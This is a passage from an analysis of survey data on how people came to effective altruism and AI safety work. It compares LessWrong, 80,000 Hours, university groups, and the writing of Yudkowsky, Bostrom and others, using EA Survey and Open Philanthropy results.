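The forum's subject matter also changed over these years. In 2016, 31% of those who answered wanted a successor to LessWrong to focus less on AI, and 13% wanted it to focus more on AI. By 2023 the site had so much material on AI alignment that the census included a question on whether this had been good for the world. The average answer was 6.7 on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes).

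A larger share of respondents also worked on or studied AI. They made up 15.6% of those who gave a field in 2023 (82 people) and 15.4% in 2024 (41 people), compared with 3% or 4% in the early censuses. As in earlier years, not all of this work was on safety. In 2024 about 45% of those who answered said they were already working on the most important problem in their field. AI alignment was a common answer when respondents were asked to name that problem, but people in every field could answer.

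In 2024, 34 of 268 people (13%) said they had found a job or an employee through the community, and another 17 said it might have helped. The question wasn't limited to AI jobs.

These results don't show how much of the Sequences people in AI safety had read. Even for the 2024 census, in which 62 people counted themselves members of the AI alignment community, the published results don't break down reading by membership. All 62 or none of them could have been among the 96 respondents who had read less than half the essays.

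The results for 2022 to 2024 include no question about AI safety courses. The closest is a 2024 question about reasoning workshops in the style of the Center for Applied Rationality. Eighteen of 269 people had been to a full workshop and another six to a single class. Screwtape's plans for 2025 listed AI alignment among the communities that might contribute a question. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* includes questions from several adjacent communities, but Screwtape was also trying to shorten it after hearing that a survey should have at most about 70 questions.

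## How many effective altruists came through LessWrong?

About a third of the people who answered the first EA Survey in 2014 had first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong. By 2024 the share had fallen to about one in fifteen. Over the same years, personal contacts and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours became the most common ways of hearing about the movement.

Respondents to the EA Survey can give one answer about where they first heard of effective altruism and several about what was important for getting them involved. Neither question is specific to AI safety, and the results don't show how much of the Sequences respondents had read.

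### LessWrong's share since 2014

The volunteer group .impact, which later became Rethink Charity, ran the 2014 survey with Charity Science. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analyses answers from 813 people who considered themselves effective altruists. LessWrong had introduced 255 of them to the movement. Friends came next with 119, followed by Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away a tenth of their income, with 82.

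Those 255 people were 31.4% of the whole sample, 34.2% of the 745 people who answered the question, and 39.1% of the 653 who chose a named source instead of "other". Later comparisons by the survey's organisers give 39.1% for 2014. The 34.2% figure best matches later surveys, which mostly report shares of everyone who answered.

LessWrong readers were probably overrepresented. At least 288 of the 813 came to the survey through a link for LessWrong, and commenters on the announcement by .impact and Charity Science criticized the sampling in detail. But LessWrong must still have mattered a good deal. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated at the time that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world. If that was right, the 255 people in the sample whom LessWrong had introduced made up between 13% and 26% of the movement, even if it had introduced nobody else. LessWrong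 also came second in a survey 80,000 Hours had done of its own members.

| First heard of effective altruism through | 2014 | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 34% | 25% | 12% | 9.6% | about 8% | – | about 6.5% |
| Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten | – | – | 5% | 6.8% | about 5% | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| Personal contact | 16% | 14% | 16% | 14% | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
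| 80,000 Hours | 5.5% | 3–5% | 8% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Local or university group | – | 3% | 5% | 5.2% | about 8% | – | about 8% |
| Podcast | – | – | – | 5.6% | about 8% | – | about 7% |

A dash marks a missing figure, and "personal contact" for 2014 covers only friends. The 2020 figures with "about" are the 2019 shares plus the reported changes. For 2024 the organisers said only that LessWrong's share was in single digits, but they also reported that 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women had first heard of the movement there. The other results imply that about a quarter of respondents were women, so the overall share was roughly 6.5%.

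The first big drop in LessWrong's share came within eighteen months. In November 2015, according to .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, LessWrong was still the most common answer, at 20% of the sample, or 25% of those who answered the question. The sample had almost tripled to 2,352 people, though, so the number of respondents who had come through LessWrong still rose, from 255 to about 470. Around 60% of respondents had got involved in 2014 or 2015.

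After that, the number of respondents who came through LessWrong fell too, from about 310 in 2018 to 205 in 2019. In *EA Survey 2019*, Moss put LessWrong level with 80,000 Hours and well behind personal contacts. It fell again in 2020, and Sleegers and Moss still listed it among the declining sources in *EA Survey 2022*. LessWrong's relaunch in late 2017 revived the forum, but the share of effective altruists who came through it never recovered.

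The decline looks less steep when Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, is counted with LessWrong. Some people who would once have found effective altruism through Alexander's posts on LessWrong probably found it through his blog instead. The two sites together accounted for about 17% of first contacts in 2018, 16% in 2019 and 13% in 2020. In 2024 their combined share was back up to about 15%, because the blog's share had nearly doubled since 2022.

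That recovery may come from how the 2024 survey reached people. About 15% of respondents had followed a link from the blog. Without them, the share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through the blog drops from 8.4% to 4.6%, almost the same as in 2022. Excluding them all makes the figure too low, since people who discovered effective altruism through a blog are more likely to see a survey advertised there. The true share is probably between the two figures.

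Some people also couldn't remember which of the two sites had come first. In 2019, Moss asked respondents for more detail about their first contact. Of the 35 who gave details after choosing Slate Star Codex, 20% mentioned LessWrong, some for this reason. So did 18% of the 75 who had ticked "I don't remember" but gave details anyway. Counting everyone who mentioned LessWrong would raise its share that year from 9.6% to only about 10%, so forgetfulness can't account for much of the decline.

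Even the people who came through LessWrong hadn't necessarily come through the rationality essays. Of the 58 who gave details in 2019, 24% mentioned HPMOR, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which is close to the share of LessWrong census respondents who had found the site through it. Another 14% mentioned an in-person event and 14% a local group. The themes Moss reported did not include the Sequences.

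### Comparing survey years and comparing cohorts

Each column of the table covers one survey year and includes everyone who answered that year, however long ago they had joined. Someone who heard about effective altruism on LessWrong in 2011 could be counted in every column. Even if LessWrong had stopped bringing in new people in 2016, it would still have accounted for some of the respondents to the 2024 survey.

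This makes the fall from about 470 people in 2015 to 205 in 2019 rather strange, because a slowdown in recruitment can't reduce the number of people already recruited. Slightly more people answered the question in 2019 than in 2015, so lower turnout doesn't explain it either. At least 265 of the LessWrong recruits from the 2015 survey must have left the movement, skipped the later survey, never seen it or given a different answer. Some of the decline in the table therefore reflects who took the survey, not just how newcomers were arriving.

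The alternative is to take a single survey and divide respondents into cohorts by the year they joined. Everyone has then answered the same question, so changes in wording or publicity between surveys matter much less. But this method only includes people who stayed. Suppose 100 people joined in 2012, 40 of them through LessWrong. If 30 of those 40 were still answering surveys in 2019, but only 30 of the other 60 were, LessWrong would seem to have brought in half of the 2012 cohort instead of 40%.

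Both methods suggest that LessWrong became a less common route into effective altruism. In the 2017 survey, Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford found that LessWrong was among the top three sources for people who joined in each year from 2009 to 2015, but not among the top five for those who joined in 2016. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, LessWrong accounted for a very large share of each cohort until about 2015 and then declined. The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2024 also found that it was less common among newer cohorts.

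The 2018 analysis also counted how many people each of the larger sources had brought in per year. Most of the counts were rising, but those for LessWrong and Giving What We Can had fallen since 2015. LessWrong's share therefore shrank partly because new routes had opened up and partly because fewer survey respondents were coming through it. The timing fits the forum's slump around 2015.

This pattern could arise if LessWrong recruits stayed longer than everyone else, which would make the older cohorts look more dependent on LessWrong than they were. But the number of LessWrong recruits in the survey more than halved between 2015 and 2019, which we wouldn't expect if they were unusually likely to stay. To settle the question, we would need to know how many of the other people who had joined by 2015 were still answering the survey in 2019.

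Separate data from the EA Facebook group support the result for recent joiners. The group asked new members how they had heard about effective altruism, and its moderators collected 100 of the answers in late 2017. Mulcahy and colleagues compared these with the answers of 406 survey respondents who belonged to the group and had joined the movement in 2016 or 2017, and found a close match. Among the 406, the most common answer was personal contact, at 19%, and the fifth most common was a TED talk, at 6%. LessWrong wasn't in the top five, so it introduced at most about 6% of them.

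Cohort figures need some caution because they can change considerably from one survey to the next. In the 2018 survey, 25% of people who had joined that year had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. In the 2019 survey, the figure for the 2018 cohort was 17%. The 2018 survey ran partway through the year, so it missed people who joined later, and the 2019 survey added some answer options, including podcasts. Some of the original joiners may also have left. Given this eight-point change, small differences between neighbouring cohorts don't mean much, but LessWrong's decline appears across many cohorts and several surveys.

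### What grew instead

80,000 Hours had the largest sustained rise, from about 5% of first contacts in 2014 to 15.8% in 2024. It had introduced 24.6% of the newest cohort in the 2024 survey. Many of these people were already looking for something like it. In 2019, 23% of those who gave details said they had searched for phrases such as "careers that do the most good", while 17% had heard about 80,000 Hours from someone they knew. Independent searching was again the most common explanation in 2022, well ahead of advertising.

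80,000 Hours also publicised the survey, which probably inflated the share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. In 2020 a quarter of respondents came through its link. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* recalculated the share without them, and it fell from 12.8% to around 8%. The same check in 2024 reduced it from 15.8% to 11.5%. As with Alexander's blog, this overcorrects, but even the reduced figure for 2024 is about twice the 2014 share.

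Personal contacts have been important throughout. Their share peaked at 22.6% in 2022 and fell to 17.9% in 2024, when they were still the most common answer. The category mostly covers friends, along with partners, relatives and colleagues, and doesn't record how those people had heard about effective altruism. If a LessWrong reader tells a flatmate about the movement, the flatmate will tick "personal contact", and LessWrong's part won't be counted. As a movement grows, more newcomers will know someone already in it, so the share coming directly from any website would tend to fall even if the website were as persuasive as ever.

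Local and university groups' share of first contacts grew from about 3% in 2015 to 8% in 2024. Part of that growth reflects a change of name, because Giving What We Can's local chapters became effective altruism groups around 2017. Giving What We Can's own share had already fallen sharply by then. It was one of the largest sources for the earliest cohorts but accounted for no more than 5% of people in any cohort after 2012, so LessWrong was not the only source to decline.

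Podcasts had a shorter boom. They introduced 15.2% of the people who got involved in 2020, and most of these named one podcast, presented by the writer Sam Harris. That year Harris had signed up to Giving What We Can's pledge for companies in an episode of the show. The 2024 survey found that podcasts had been important for people who joined between 2015 and 2022 and less so for more recent cohorts. (The EA Survey's category for books, articles and blog posts remained one of the larger ones throughout.)

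### LessWrong as a later influence

The surveys also asked what was important for getting involved. LessWrong came first here too in 2014, with 316 people saying it had helped them get more involved, compared with 267 for GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities. Later comparisons put LessWrong's share that year at 44.1%. It had dropped to around 20% by 2017 and has stayed there since, while LessWrong's share of first contacts roughly halved between 2018 and 2024.

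| Important for getting involved | 2014 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 44% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% |
| 80,000 Hours | about 20% | 47–48% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Personal contact | about 30% | 34–35% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| Local or university group | about 10% | 23.5% | 36.8% | 30.6% |

In 2024, about three times as many people named LessWrong as an influence as had first heard of effective altruism there, so at least about two-thirds of those who named it must have first heard of effective altruism elsewhere. In 2014, the minimum was 61 of the 316 people who named it, or 19%. LessWrong seems to have become a place that many effective altruists discover after joining the movement.

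That 20% is easy to overinterpret because people could tick as many influences as they liked, and those who ticked any in 2024 chose 3.7 on average. 80,000 Hours, personal contacts, GiveWell, effective altruism groups and Alexander's blog all had higher shares than LessWrong. The blog's share was 25.4%, but it fell to 16.8% when the organisers removed everyone who had come to the survey through the blog.

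Recent cohorts also name LessWrong less often than older ones. In 2019 Moss described a dramatic decline across cohorts, and the pattern was still there in 2022 and 2024, though the numbers for the earliest cohorts were small. Newcomers have had less time to come across any of the influences and tick fewer boxes, so the 2022 and 2024 analyses measured each influence as a share of all the boxes a cohort had ticked. This doesn't entirely solve the problem if people tend to discover LessWrong late. Someone who joined through a university group in 2023 might not start reading it until 2026.

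### First contact and concern about AI

Few of the published results connect this to AI, and the most direct figure comes from the 2018 survey. Among people who favoured work on AI or the long-term future, 26% had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12% of the whole sample. No other source was nearly as overrepresented in this group.

LessWrong was therefore more than twice as common a starting point for this group as for effective altruists in general, three years after its recruitment had begun to fall. Still, nearly three-quarters of the group had started elsewhere. The comparison also did not account for when people had joined. LessWrong recruits had typically been in the movement longer, which may have given them more opportunity to become concerned about AI. Some had surely worried about AI before they heard of effective altruism, since AI was a major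 topic on LessWrong.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* adjusted for other differences between respondents and found that LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of non-members of rating AI risk as a top priority (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). For example, if 20% of comparable non-members gave AI the top rating, about 38% of members would. People who had got involved through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of those who hadn't.

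These results cover LessWrong membership and naming 80,000 Hours as an influence, neither of which is the same as first contact. Rethink Charity's analysts also warned that the associations were probably overestimates. Their models explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in people's ratings, so they left out most of what leads some effective altruists to prioritise AI and others malaria.

People often change causes after they join. In the same survey, 42% of respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with, and most of them had moved away from global poverty. Of the people who chose the long-term future when they had to pick a single broad cause, 55% had changed cause since joining. A person who first heard of the movement through a talk about malaria nets could easily end up in AI safety, and a first-contact question would link their career to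 that talk.

At Todd's request, a second article from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* looked at where the most committed people came from. It used membership of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as a sign of deeper involvement. About 20% of respondents were members, and a disproportionate number of them had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. However, LessWrong had recruited most heavily in the early years, and people who had been around longer were much more likely to have joined the forum. Statistical models meant to separate the effect of LessWrong from the effect of time in the movement were no better than chance at identifying forum members.

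Later surveys asked people directly how engaged they were. In 2024, the share who had come through LessWrong didn't differ clearly between the highly engaged and the less engaged. The highly engaged were more likely to have come through a personal contact (19.9%, against 15.6% of the less engaged) or a group (10.1% against 6.4%), and less likely to have come through Alexander's blog or 80,000 Hours.

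Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that highly engaged respondents give AI a higher priority than less engaged respondents do. This finding and the 2018 forum result do not together show that LessWrong recruits drove the movement's interest in AI, because the people who came through LessWrong and the highly engaged people who prioritise AI could be largely different people.

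In 2024, people who first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong made up less than a fifth of the respondents who rated AI risk as a top priority. That year 35% of respondents gave AI risk that rating, level with global health as the highest-rated cause. Only about 6.5% had first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, so their share of the group would be below a fifth even if all of them had rated AI risk as a top priority. LessWrong's share has probably fallen since 2018, when it was 26%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 2018 one used a different definition of support for AI. Concern about AI rose in the survey throughout the period in which a shrinking share of respondents first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong.

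The upper limit is much higher for influence. About 20% of respondents said LessWrong was important for getting them involved, so it could have influenced more than half of those who gave AI the top rating. The published results don't show how many people were in both groups.

The EA Survey also misses people who went from LessWrong into AI safety without identifying with effective altruism. One commenter on the 2022 results suggested that LessWrong readers might have a low opinion of the movement's official spaces and so be less likely to see the survey. If so, these figures understate how many people LessWrong has brought into AI safety. Surveys of people already working on AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy's, can include such people whether or not they call themselves effective altruists.

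## What did people working on AI risk name as their main influences?

People working on AI risk and similar dangers most often named university groups and 80,000 Hours. In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked 329 of them for the four things that had mattered most to their careers. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing, more than any other author's. Only 2% named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals.

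Open Philanthropy had run a similar survey in 2020. These two surveys come closest to describing people who entered the field, but neither covered AI safety alone. Some respondents worked on pandemics, and others on recruiting people to effective altruism.

### Who answered in 2020

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to the first survey, which ran from September to November 2020, and 217 answered. That response rate of about 90% is very high for a questionnaire that probably took three hours, though the $200 payment presumably helped.

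The invitations went mostly to people Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers already knew. The advisers recommended people who did, or might do, work to protect humanity's long-term future and whose careers seemed likely to do an unusual amount of good. They were also meant to choose people they had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since mid-2017. Some advisers worked for organisations the survey covered, so they may have recommended people those organisations had helped.

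This process deliberately left out the earliest entrants and also missed the newest, though not by design. The median respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at age 20, and advisers seem to have noticed people two to four years after that. Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences in the data had their effect between 2015 and 2018. Someone who read the Sequences in 2008 and joined Yudkowsky's institute in 2010 would probably not have been invited. The survey therefore shows whether the essays still mattered to people who arrived later, but not whether they were the usual way into the field in its first years.

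In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. The categories included technical AI research, AI policy, other AI work such as forecasting, global priorities research, and building the effective altruism and rationality communities. About 15% had a clear interest in more than one area, and many others were young and undecided. Some 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's 15 top-ranked universities. The sample was unlikely to include self-taught programmers whom none of the advisers had met.

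### Four measures of influence

The first part of the questionnaire was open-ended. Respondents thought back to their teens and described whatever had increased their "expected positive impact" compared with people of similar ability and background. They then picked the four factors that had mattered most. For each item, the organisers calculated its share of all the top factors and the share of respondents who had mentioned it anywhere in this part.

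People could name anything as a factor, including medical school or a supportive family. The 217 respondents picked 867 top factors, and about 62% of these were neither specific people nor on the organisers' list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places. The percentages for individual items are therefore very small. If 15 respondents had picked the same book, it would have been a top factor for 7% of people but only 1.7% of all the factors picked.

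Later in the questionnaire, respondents saw the list of 34 items and rated how each had affected them. The organisers converted the ratings into "impact points". An item earned 1 point if it had slightly helped someone, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and it lost the same amounts for hindering them. When someone ticked more than one answer for an item, the organisers took the average, so ticking both "slightly hindered" (−1) and "helped" (+3) gave the item 1 point. An item's score was its share of the points for all items.

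For the fourth measure, respondents named the three items on the list that had helped them most, and the organisers calculated each item's share of these "top influences".

The choice of measure matters for works like the Sequences, which many people sample and some read to the end. With impact points, ten people who found the essays slightly helpful count as much as one person whose life the essays changed. With top factors or top influences, those ten people would probably not count at all. Counting mentions gives slight influences too much weight, because a passing reference to an essay counts as much as a report that it changed someone's life.

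The organisers also calculated a weighted version of every measure, in which respondents counted for more if Open Philanthropy's advisers expected their careers to be more valuable. The advisers' weights were guesses, and they changed some results considerably. OpenAI, for example, scored much higher in the weighted figures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

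Showing people a list changed their answers too. In the weighted figures, local and student groups came first or tied with 80,000 Hours on both open-ended measures, but fourth or seventh on the two that used the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second when people saw its name on the list, and 13th or 15th when they didn't. It ran the survey, which wasn't anonymous, and some people may have credited it for projects it had funded.

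Respondents weren't always consistent either. In a sample of 50, about a fifth had picked a listed item as a top factor in their lives, then left it out of their top three and chose another listed item instead. The organisers advised readers to give the four measures about equal weight and to treat all the results with some suspicion.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Singer

Seven of the 34 items did well on most of the measures. Three were the works of individual writers: Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries should do far more for the world's poor and for animals. The other four were 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. Rose put LessWrong in a second tier with OpenAI and the Center for Applied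 Rationality, because their results depended more on which measure was used.

The organisers had asked respondents to credit Yudkowsky's writing separately from LessWrong, so its high position doesn't just reflect the forum's popularity. These respondents had typically first heard of these ideas in 2015, six years after Yudkowsky finished most of the essays and a year after *Superintelligence* came out. If Bostrom's book was replacing the essays as an influence, it hadn't fully done so among this group.

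None of the 34 items received more than 10% of the total impact points. That includes Yudkowsky's works, so for these respondents his essays were one strong influence among many. The most successful item had about 40 times as many points as the least successful. Before the survey, the organisers had thought it plausible that a few projects would be over a hundred times more important than the rest.

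Depending on the measure, organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit, all written works combined 20% to 30%, and groups and discussion sites 10% to 20%. These shares partly reflect which items the organisers chose to list, since a longer list of books would have given respondents more chances to credit books. The open-ended question about top factors partly avoids this problem, and also lets us count the people respondents had dealt with directly. In answers to that question, organisations received about 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%.

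When people answered without a list to choose from, groups were by far the most common of the 34 items among the top factors, before any weighting, according to Rose. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a group. University groups earned about 64% of the impact points for all groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone earned 44%. However, quite a few of the people who credited a group had founded or run it. Someone who starts a student group is probably keen already, so the group may have been as much a result of their interest as a cause of it.

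The organisers classed ten of the 34 items as rationalist, meaning associated with LessWrong and its community. On average, people reported more negative feelings about these ten than about the others, and more negative effects from them. Some rationalist items were exceptions, and some had a large positive effect overall despite the criticism. Negative effects were rare, making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few items.

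The negative reactions to the rationalist items matter more than their number suggests. Rose called the survey mainly data about success stories, because people whom these ideas had put off completely wouldn't have been invited. If even those who stayed had more complaints about rationalist organisations and writing, more people may have left because of them. The survey can't show how many left, or whether the Sequences were the reason.

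### How the 2020 respondents first heard

Open Philanthropy also asked the 217 people how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as Bostrom's work on human extinction and the rationality taught on LessWrong. One of the organisers read every answer and gave each one up to three labels. LessWrong and HPMOR had separate labels, which is rare in these surveys.

Personal contact was the most common label, applied to about 26% of respondents, compared with 16.3% in the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities ran among effective altruists the same year. No individual had introduced more than two of the respondents. The forum LessWrong and the novel HPMOR together accounted for a small minority, though a somewhat larger share than in the EA Survey, where LessWrong's was about 8%.

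The organiser used some judgement in assigning the labels. If a friend had casually recommended HPMOR and the respondent then read it all and moved on to LessWrong, the organiser counted the novel as the first contact, because anyone could have played the friend's part. In the EA Survey, where people choose their own answer, the same person might have ticked "personal contact". This could explain some of the difference between the two surveys.

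Bostrom's work was one of the seven strongest influences, but it introduced fewer people to these ideas than classes at school or university did, and those introduced only about 4%. Most of the people Bostrom influenced must have found the work after they had heard of effective altruism or LessWrong. Some may have met Bostrom's arguments second-hand. The blog Wait But Why, which wasn't on the organisers' list, introduced several respondents through an article on superintelligence that drew on Bostrom's work.

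About 6% of respondents mentioned discovering two sets of ideas separately, such as rationality and effective altruism, and only later learning that they were connected. The organisers hadn't asked about this, so the true share is probably higher.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with a larger group. This group included staff at AI companies, research and policy organisations, and organisations that recruit and train people for the field, as well as promising people early in their careers. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published figures from the open-ended question, in which people listed the four influences most important to their current careers. The table gives rough 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

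| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | People (of 329) | Share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% | 21–30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | 16–25% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% | 9–15% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | 8–15% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% | 3–8% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% | 3–7% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% | 2–6% |
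| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% | 2–6% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% | 2–6% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% | 1–5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% | 1–4% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% | 1–4% |

MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and MATS is a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Respondents could name up to four influences, so the same respondent can be counted in several rows.

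The intervals account only for chance, as if Open Philanthropy's 329 people were a random sample of everyone in the field. On that assumption, university groups and 80,000 Hours were clearly ahead of Yudkowsky's writing, which was clearly ahead of Bostrom's and Ord's. The order of the bottom half of the table could easily be due to chance.

But the sample wasn't random. Bergal, who works on the Open Philanthropy team that ran the survey, warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field. Those organisations would naturally suggest people they had helped. We'd have to remove 45 people who named a university group but not Yudkowsky, about one in seven respondents, to bring university groups down to the level of Yudkowsky's writing. Selection bias on that scale is possible. The bias would have to be much larger to put the online course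 ahead of Yudkowsky's writing.

Respondents also knew that the survey came from Bergal's team, which funds many of these projects. Bergal accepts that this may have brought such projects to mind, and 60% of respondents named at least one that the team was funding at the time. This effect would have favored 80,000 Hours more than Yudkowsky's writing, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks.

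80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* has since used the 60% figure to argue for this kind of work. It cites the figure as "over 60%" and describes the respondents as people in the field, but some of them were only likely to enter it, and others worked on different risks. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the result, because it was the second most common answer in the survey.

A rough comparison suggests that a smaller share of people named Yudkowsky's works as a top factor in 2020 than in 2023, when 11% did. In the unweighted list of top factors for 2020, groups came first, and the items in third, fourth and fifth place were each named by fewer than 16 of the 217 people. Yudkowsky's works must therefore have come second or below fifth. Second place probably belonged to 80,000 Hours, which was at or near the top of the weighted list. If so, fewer than 16 people, or at most about 7%,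 named Yudkowsky's works.

That isn't good evidence of a rise, because the samples and question wording differed, and the organisers may have split Yudkowsky's works across more than one item in 2020. But it also doesn't support the view that the essays were losing influence among entrants in these years.

### What counts as "Eliezer's writing"

Bergal labelled the 37 answers "Eliezer's writing", which could mean the Sequences, HPMOR or anything else Yudkowsky had published. At most 11% of respondents put the Sequences in their top four, and the figure may be much lower.

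Another candidate is Yudkowsky's April 2022 post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which was extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a 2024 fundraising appeal by the organisation that runs LessWrong, quotes a comment about Yudkowsky's post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth wouldn't have been surprised if most of the people who got into alignment over the following year had done so mainly because of the post. Several newcomers had told Wentworth that they hadn't realised how bad things looked, or had thought MIRI was dealing with the problem.

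Wentworth was guessing from occasional conversations, and the organisation that quoted the guess was citing LessWrong's published work to ask for money. The 2023 survey is of little use for checking it because, according to Bergal, it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. If Wentworth was even partly right, some of those 37 people may have been thinking of one alarming post rather than the Sequences, several hundred essays on how to reason. Yudkowsky's influence could then have risen while that of the Sequences fell.

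The figure for LessWrong may be low because people who found the essays on the site could name either the site or the essays' author, and authors are easier to remember. If nobody named both, 49 people (15% of the sample) named one or the other.

It is also unclear whether people who chose Bostrom or Ord meant their books, such as *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, or their papers and articles. Even if every answer referred to a book and nobody chose both authors, that is only 24 people, compared with the 37 who chose Yudkowsky.

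### Why the course scored so low

The fact that only five people named AGI Safety Fundamentals is weak evidence that the course had little effect, because it was only about two years old at the time of the survey. In 2020, people had typically taken two to four years to go from first hearing of these ideas to an adviser's recommendation. If the same delay applied in 2023, the survey was most likely to include people who had first heard of the ideas between 2019 and 2021. Many of those who took the course in 2022 would still have been students or job applicants, although the survey included some people at that stage.

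Counting top-four answers also mixes up how many people something reached with how much it affected them. Suppose that 30 of the 329 respondents had taken the online course and 240 had read some of Yudkowsky's work (the 30 and 240 are invented). The five who named the course would then be 17% of those who took it, and the 37 who named Yudkowsky would be 15% of those who had read him. The course would have been slightly more influential per person reached, with about a seventh as many mentions.

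Some of the course's influence may also be counted under university groups in the table. Bergal's label covers only the online version, but student groups used the same material in weekly reading groups. Adam Kaufman, who now works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team. When asked what had mattered most, he credited the Harvard team and the friends he made there, an answer that would count towards university groups in a survey.

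The surveys probably understate the influence of books and essays too, because people tend to remember other people better than a syllabus. A student group might hand out *The Precipice* or spend an evening on one of the Sequences, and its members would still name the group as their influence.

### How the routes combined

Kaufman's story is one of nine that Bergal collected from people who had recently entered the field and now do work Bergal considers valuable. Bergal calls the selection somewhat cherry-picked and wrote the post to encourage more people to recruit and train others. The stories show that one person's route can include an essay, a book, a group and a course, but not how common any route is.

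Ryan Kidd, who has helped to lead MATS since late 2022, encountered most of the routes discussed here. At school he read HPMOR and LessWrong, but he didn't expect human-level AI to arrive soon. Around 2020 he came across the idea again through effective altruism while studying for a doctorate in physics. He helped to run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, and his interests moved from climate change to nuclear winter. *The Precipice* persuaded him that AI was the most urgent risk. He then took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, applied unsuccessfully for two research positions and joined the MATS pilot.

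Kidd also ranked what had mattered most. The university group came first, followed by *The Precipice* and a 2022 workshop called Icecone, which brought him from Australia to Berkeley and introduced him to researchers and funders. HPMOR came fourth, because it taught him about "heroic responsibility" and led him to LessWrong and the Sequences. A MATS reading group came fifth, partly because it had prepared him for the programme's research phase in Berkeley. The research phase itself came seventh, though he said it had started his career. The AI Safety Fundamentals course wasn't on the list.

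If Kidd had given the same answers in the 2023 survey, only the first four would have counted. University groups, Ord's writing and Yudkowsky's writing would each have received one mention, and MATS and the course none. A first-contact question would have listed him as an HPMOR reader, which is accurate but omits the years when he had read about AI risk and wasn't planning to work on it.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a similar gap. He read Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR at 14 and found both LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At university he was still fairly sure that he would go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". The effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours made him take it more seriously, but he committed to it only after a year of internships and a job offer from Anthropic.

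Books appear in four of the nine stories, often near the beginning. In 2015 someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, was given *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours through an internet search and then read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. When asked what had been most important, none of the three named the book. Hobbhahn named personal grants, MATS and people who were already worried about AI. Wu credited the Harvard AI Safety Team, and Brewer credited a summer fellowship and a circle of friends at Oxford. Only Kidd, the fourth, included a book among his main influences.

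Bergal speculates that events and programmes often make people consider changing careers after they have followed the subject online with some detachment. Nanda's and Kidd's stories fit that description, but Bergal's team, which funds events and programmes, chose the stories. Wentworth's newcomers would fit it less well, because they seem to have changed direction after reading one post.

Bergal also thinks the usual order of these steps has changed. Before 2023, many more people doing valuable work in AI safety had come to it through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. Nearly everyone in both surveys entered the field before the change Bergal describes.

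## Did books become the main way in?

Books probably did not become the main way people came to AI safety. In the EA Survey, books introduced about 6% of respondents to effective altruism in 2019 and 6% or 7% in 2024, and most of the titles people named were about charity. Many people interested in AI safety had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on AI risk, but there is little evidence that most of them first heard of the subject there.

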